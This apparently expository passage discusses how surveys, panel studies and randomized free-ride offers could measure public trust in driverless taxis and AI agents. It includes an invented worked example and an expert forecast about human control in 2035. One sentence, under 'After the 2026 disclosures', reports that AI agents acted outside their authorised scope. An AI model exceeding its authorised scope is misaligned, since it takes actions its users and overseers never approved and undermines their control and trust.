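A survey of the general public avoids these problems but includes few people with experience. Suppose 5 per cent of adults had ridden in a driverless taxi, and this had raised the share of them who trusted the cars by 20 percentage points. National trust would rise by only one point, which is less than the margin of error in Pew's latest survey. A national survey could therefore show steady fear even if riding in the cars greatly reassured people.

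Residents of a city with driverless taxis are a third group to ask. Many see the cars every day without riding in them, and pedestrians and cyclists have to rely on the cars' decisions without having agreed to. Residents' answers also depend on whether they are asked about riding in the taxis or about where the city should allow them. One resident may never want to ride in a driverless taxi but think the city should allow them, while another may enjoy riding in them but want fewer outside her children's school.

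A panel study, which interviews the same people more than once, would show how much riders differed from other residents before the service began. In this invented example, researchers ask residents whether they would trust a driverless taxi:

| Residents | Before the service began | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Those who went on to ride | 70% | 85% |
| Those who never rode | 30% | 35% |

A survey at the end of the year would show a gap in trust of 50 percentage points between riders and everyone else, but 40 points of it existed before anyone had taken a ride. Trust rose by 15 points among riders and by 5 among the others, so riding might account for the remaining 10 points. Even that estimate could be too high, because some people may have decided to ride after their opinion was already improving for another reason, such as a friend's recommendation.

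Researchers could deal with this by giving free rides to a random half of the residents in a study. Suppose 40 per cent of those offered a free ride take a driverless taxi, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Three months later, 46 per cent of the first group trust the cars, against 40 per cent of the second. Since the groups were alike at the start, the offer raised trust by 6 points. It persuaded only an extra 30 per cent to ride, so the estimated effect on those people is:

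6 ÷ 0.30 = 20 percentage points

This calculation assumes that the offer changed opinions only by getting people to ride. If the free ride also made residents grateful to the company, the estimate would be too high. With 1,000 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 34 points. The estimate would also apply only to people who needed a free ride to try the service, who may react differently from those who were eager to pay.

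The effect of a crash or breakdown on opinion is harder to measure because researchers cannot plan for it. If stalled driverless taxis block streets in one city, researchers can compare the change in opinion there with the change in another city that has driverless taxis. This comparison could fail after a fatal crash because the news would reach both cities. If trust fell equally in each, the crash would seem to have had no effect. To detect the fall, researchers would need to have surveyed the same people shortly before the crash.

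Regular riders might react less to a reported crash than other people do, because they can weigh it against dozens of safe trips. However, if passengers react as participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments did to a forecasting model's mistakes, a driverless taxi service could lose their trust after a crash even if it has a better safety record than human drivers. The forecasting mistakes injured no one, so the experiments are only a rough guide to what passengers would do.

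### After the 2026 disclosures

In July 2026, AI companies began disclosing that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope. Pew Research Center published its latest figures on concern in August, but the interviews had ended on 28 June, so the figures cannot show whether the disclosures changed public opinion.

They do provide a baseline. If a later survey had the same margin of error, a change of more than about 2.5 points in the share of concerned people would be unlikely to be due to chance. Such a change would still not prove that the disclosures caused it. Concern among adults under 30 had already risen by 8 points in each of the previous two years, so another rise of that size would continue the trend.

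The question could also miss a real change. Someone already more concerned than excited would give the same answer if she became much more worried. She might also stop letting an agent buy things without her approval while her general opinion of AI stayed the same. To detect such a change, pollsters would have to ask repeatedly what people would let an agent do alone, such as spend 50 euros or cancel a contract.

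### Experts' forecast for 2035

In the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Elon University and Pew Research Center asked technology experts and other engaged internet users whether systems in 2035 would be designed to let people "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" relevant to their lives. Elon University's *Credited Responses* (2023) reports that 56 per cent answered no and 44 per cent answered yes.

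The participants were not a representative sample of experts or the public, so the result shows only what they thought. The summary also describes the 44 per cent as those who "hope or expect" that humans will have control. People can hope for an outcome without thinking it likely, so fewer than 44 per cent may have expected humans to have control.

Some participants argued that the companies and governments running these systems have little incentive to give users more control, and that people will accept automated decisions for convenience. Others expected businesses to protect users' control in order to keep customers. Paul Jones, an emeritus professor of information science, pointed out that people can override a search engine's defaults but mostly don't. The futurist Jamais Cascio thought many people would believe they were in control while machines limited the options they saw.

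These comments show why the forecast will be hard to judge even in 2035. A system might have a clear override button that almost nobody uses. Its designers and a critic could both claim that events had proved them right, the designers because they had made control easy and the critic because the machine had real authority.

More specific predictions will be easier to check. In Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, the computer scientist Raymond Perrault expected people to delegate many simple investment decisions, but could not see life-and-death health decisions ever being fully automated. He also doubted that self-driving cars would operate at scale outside controlled conditions until highly reliable AI was available. Driverless taxis may already have proved him wrong, depending partly on whether a service limited to parts of a city counts as controlled conditions.
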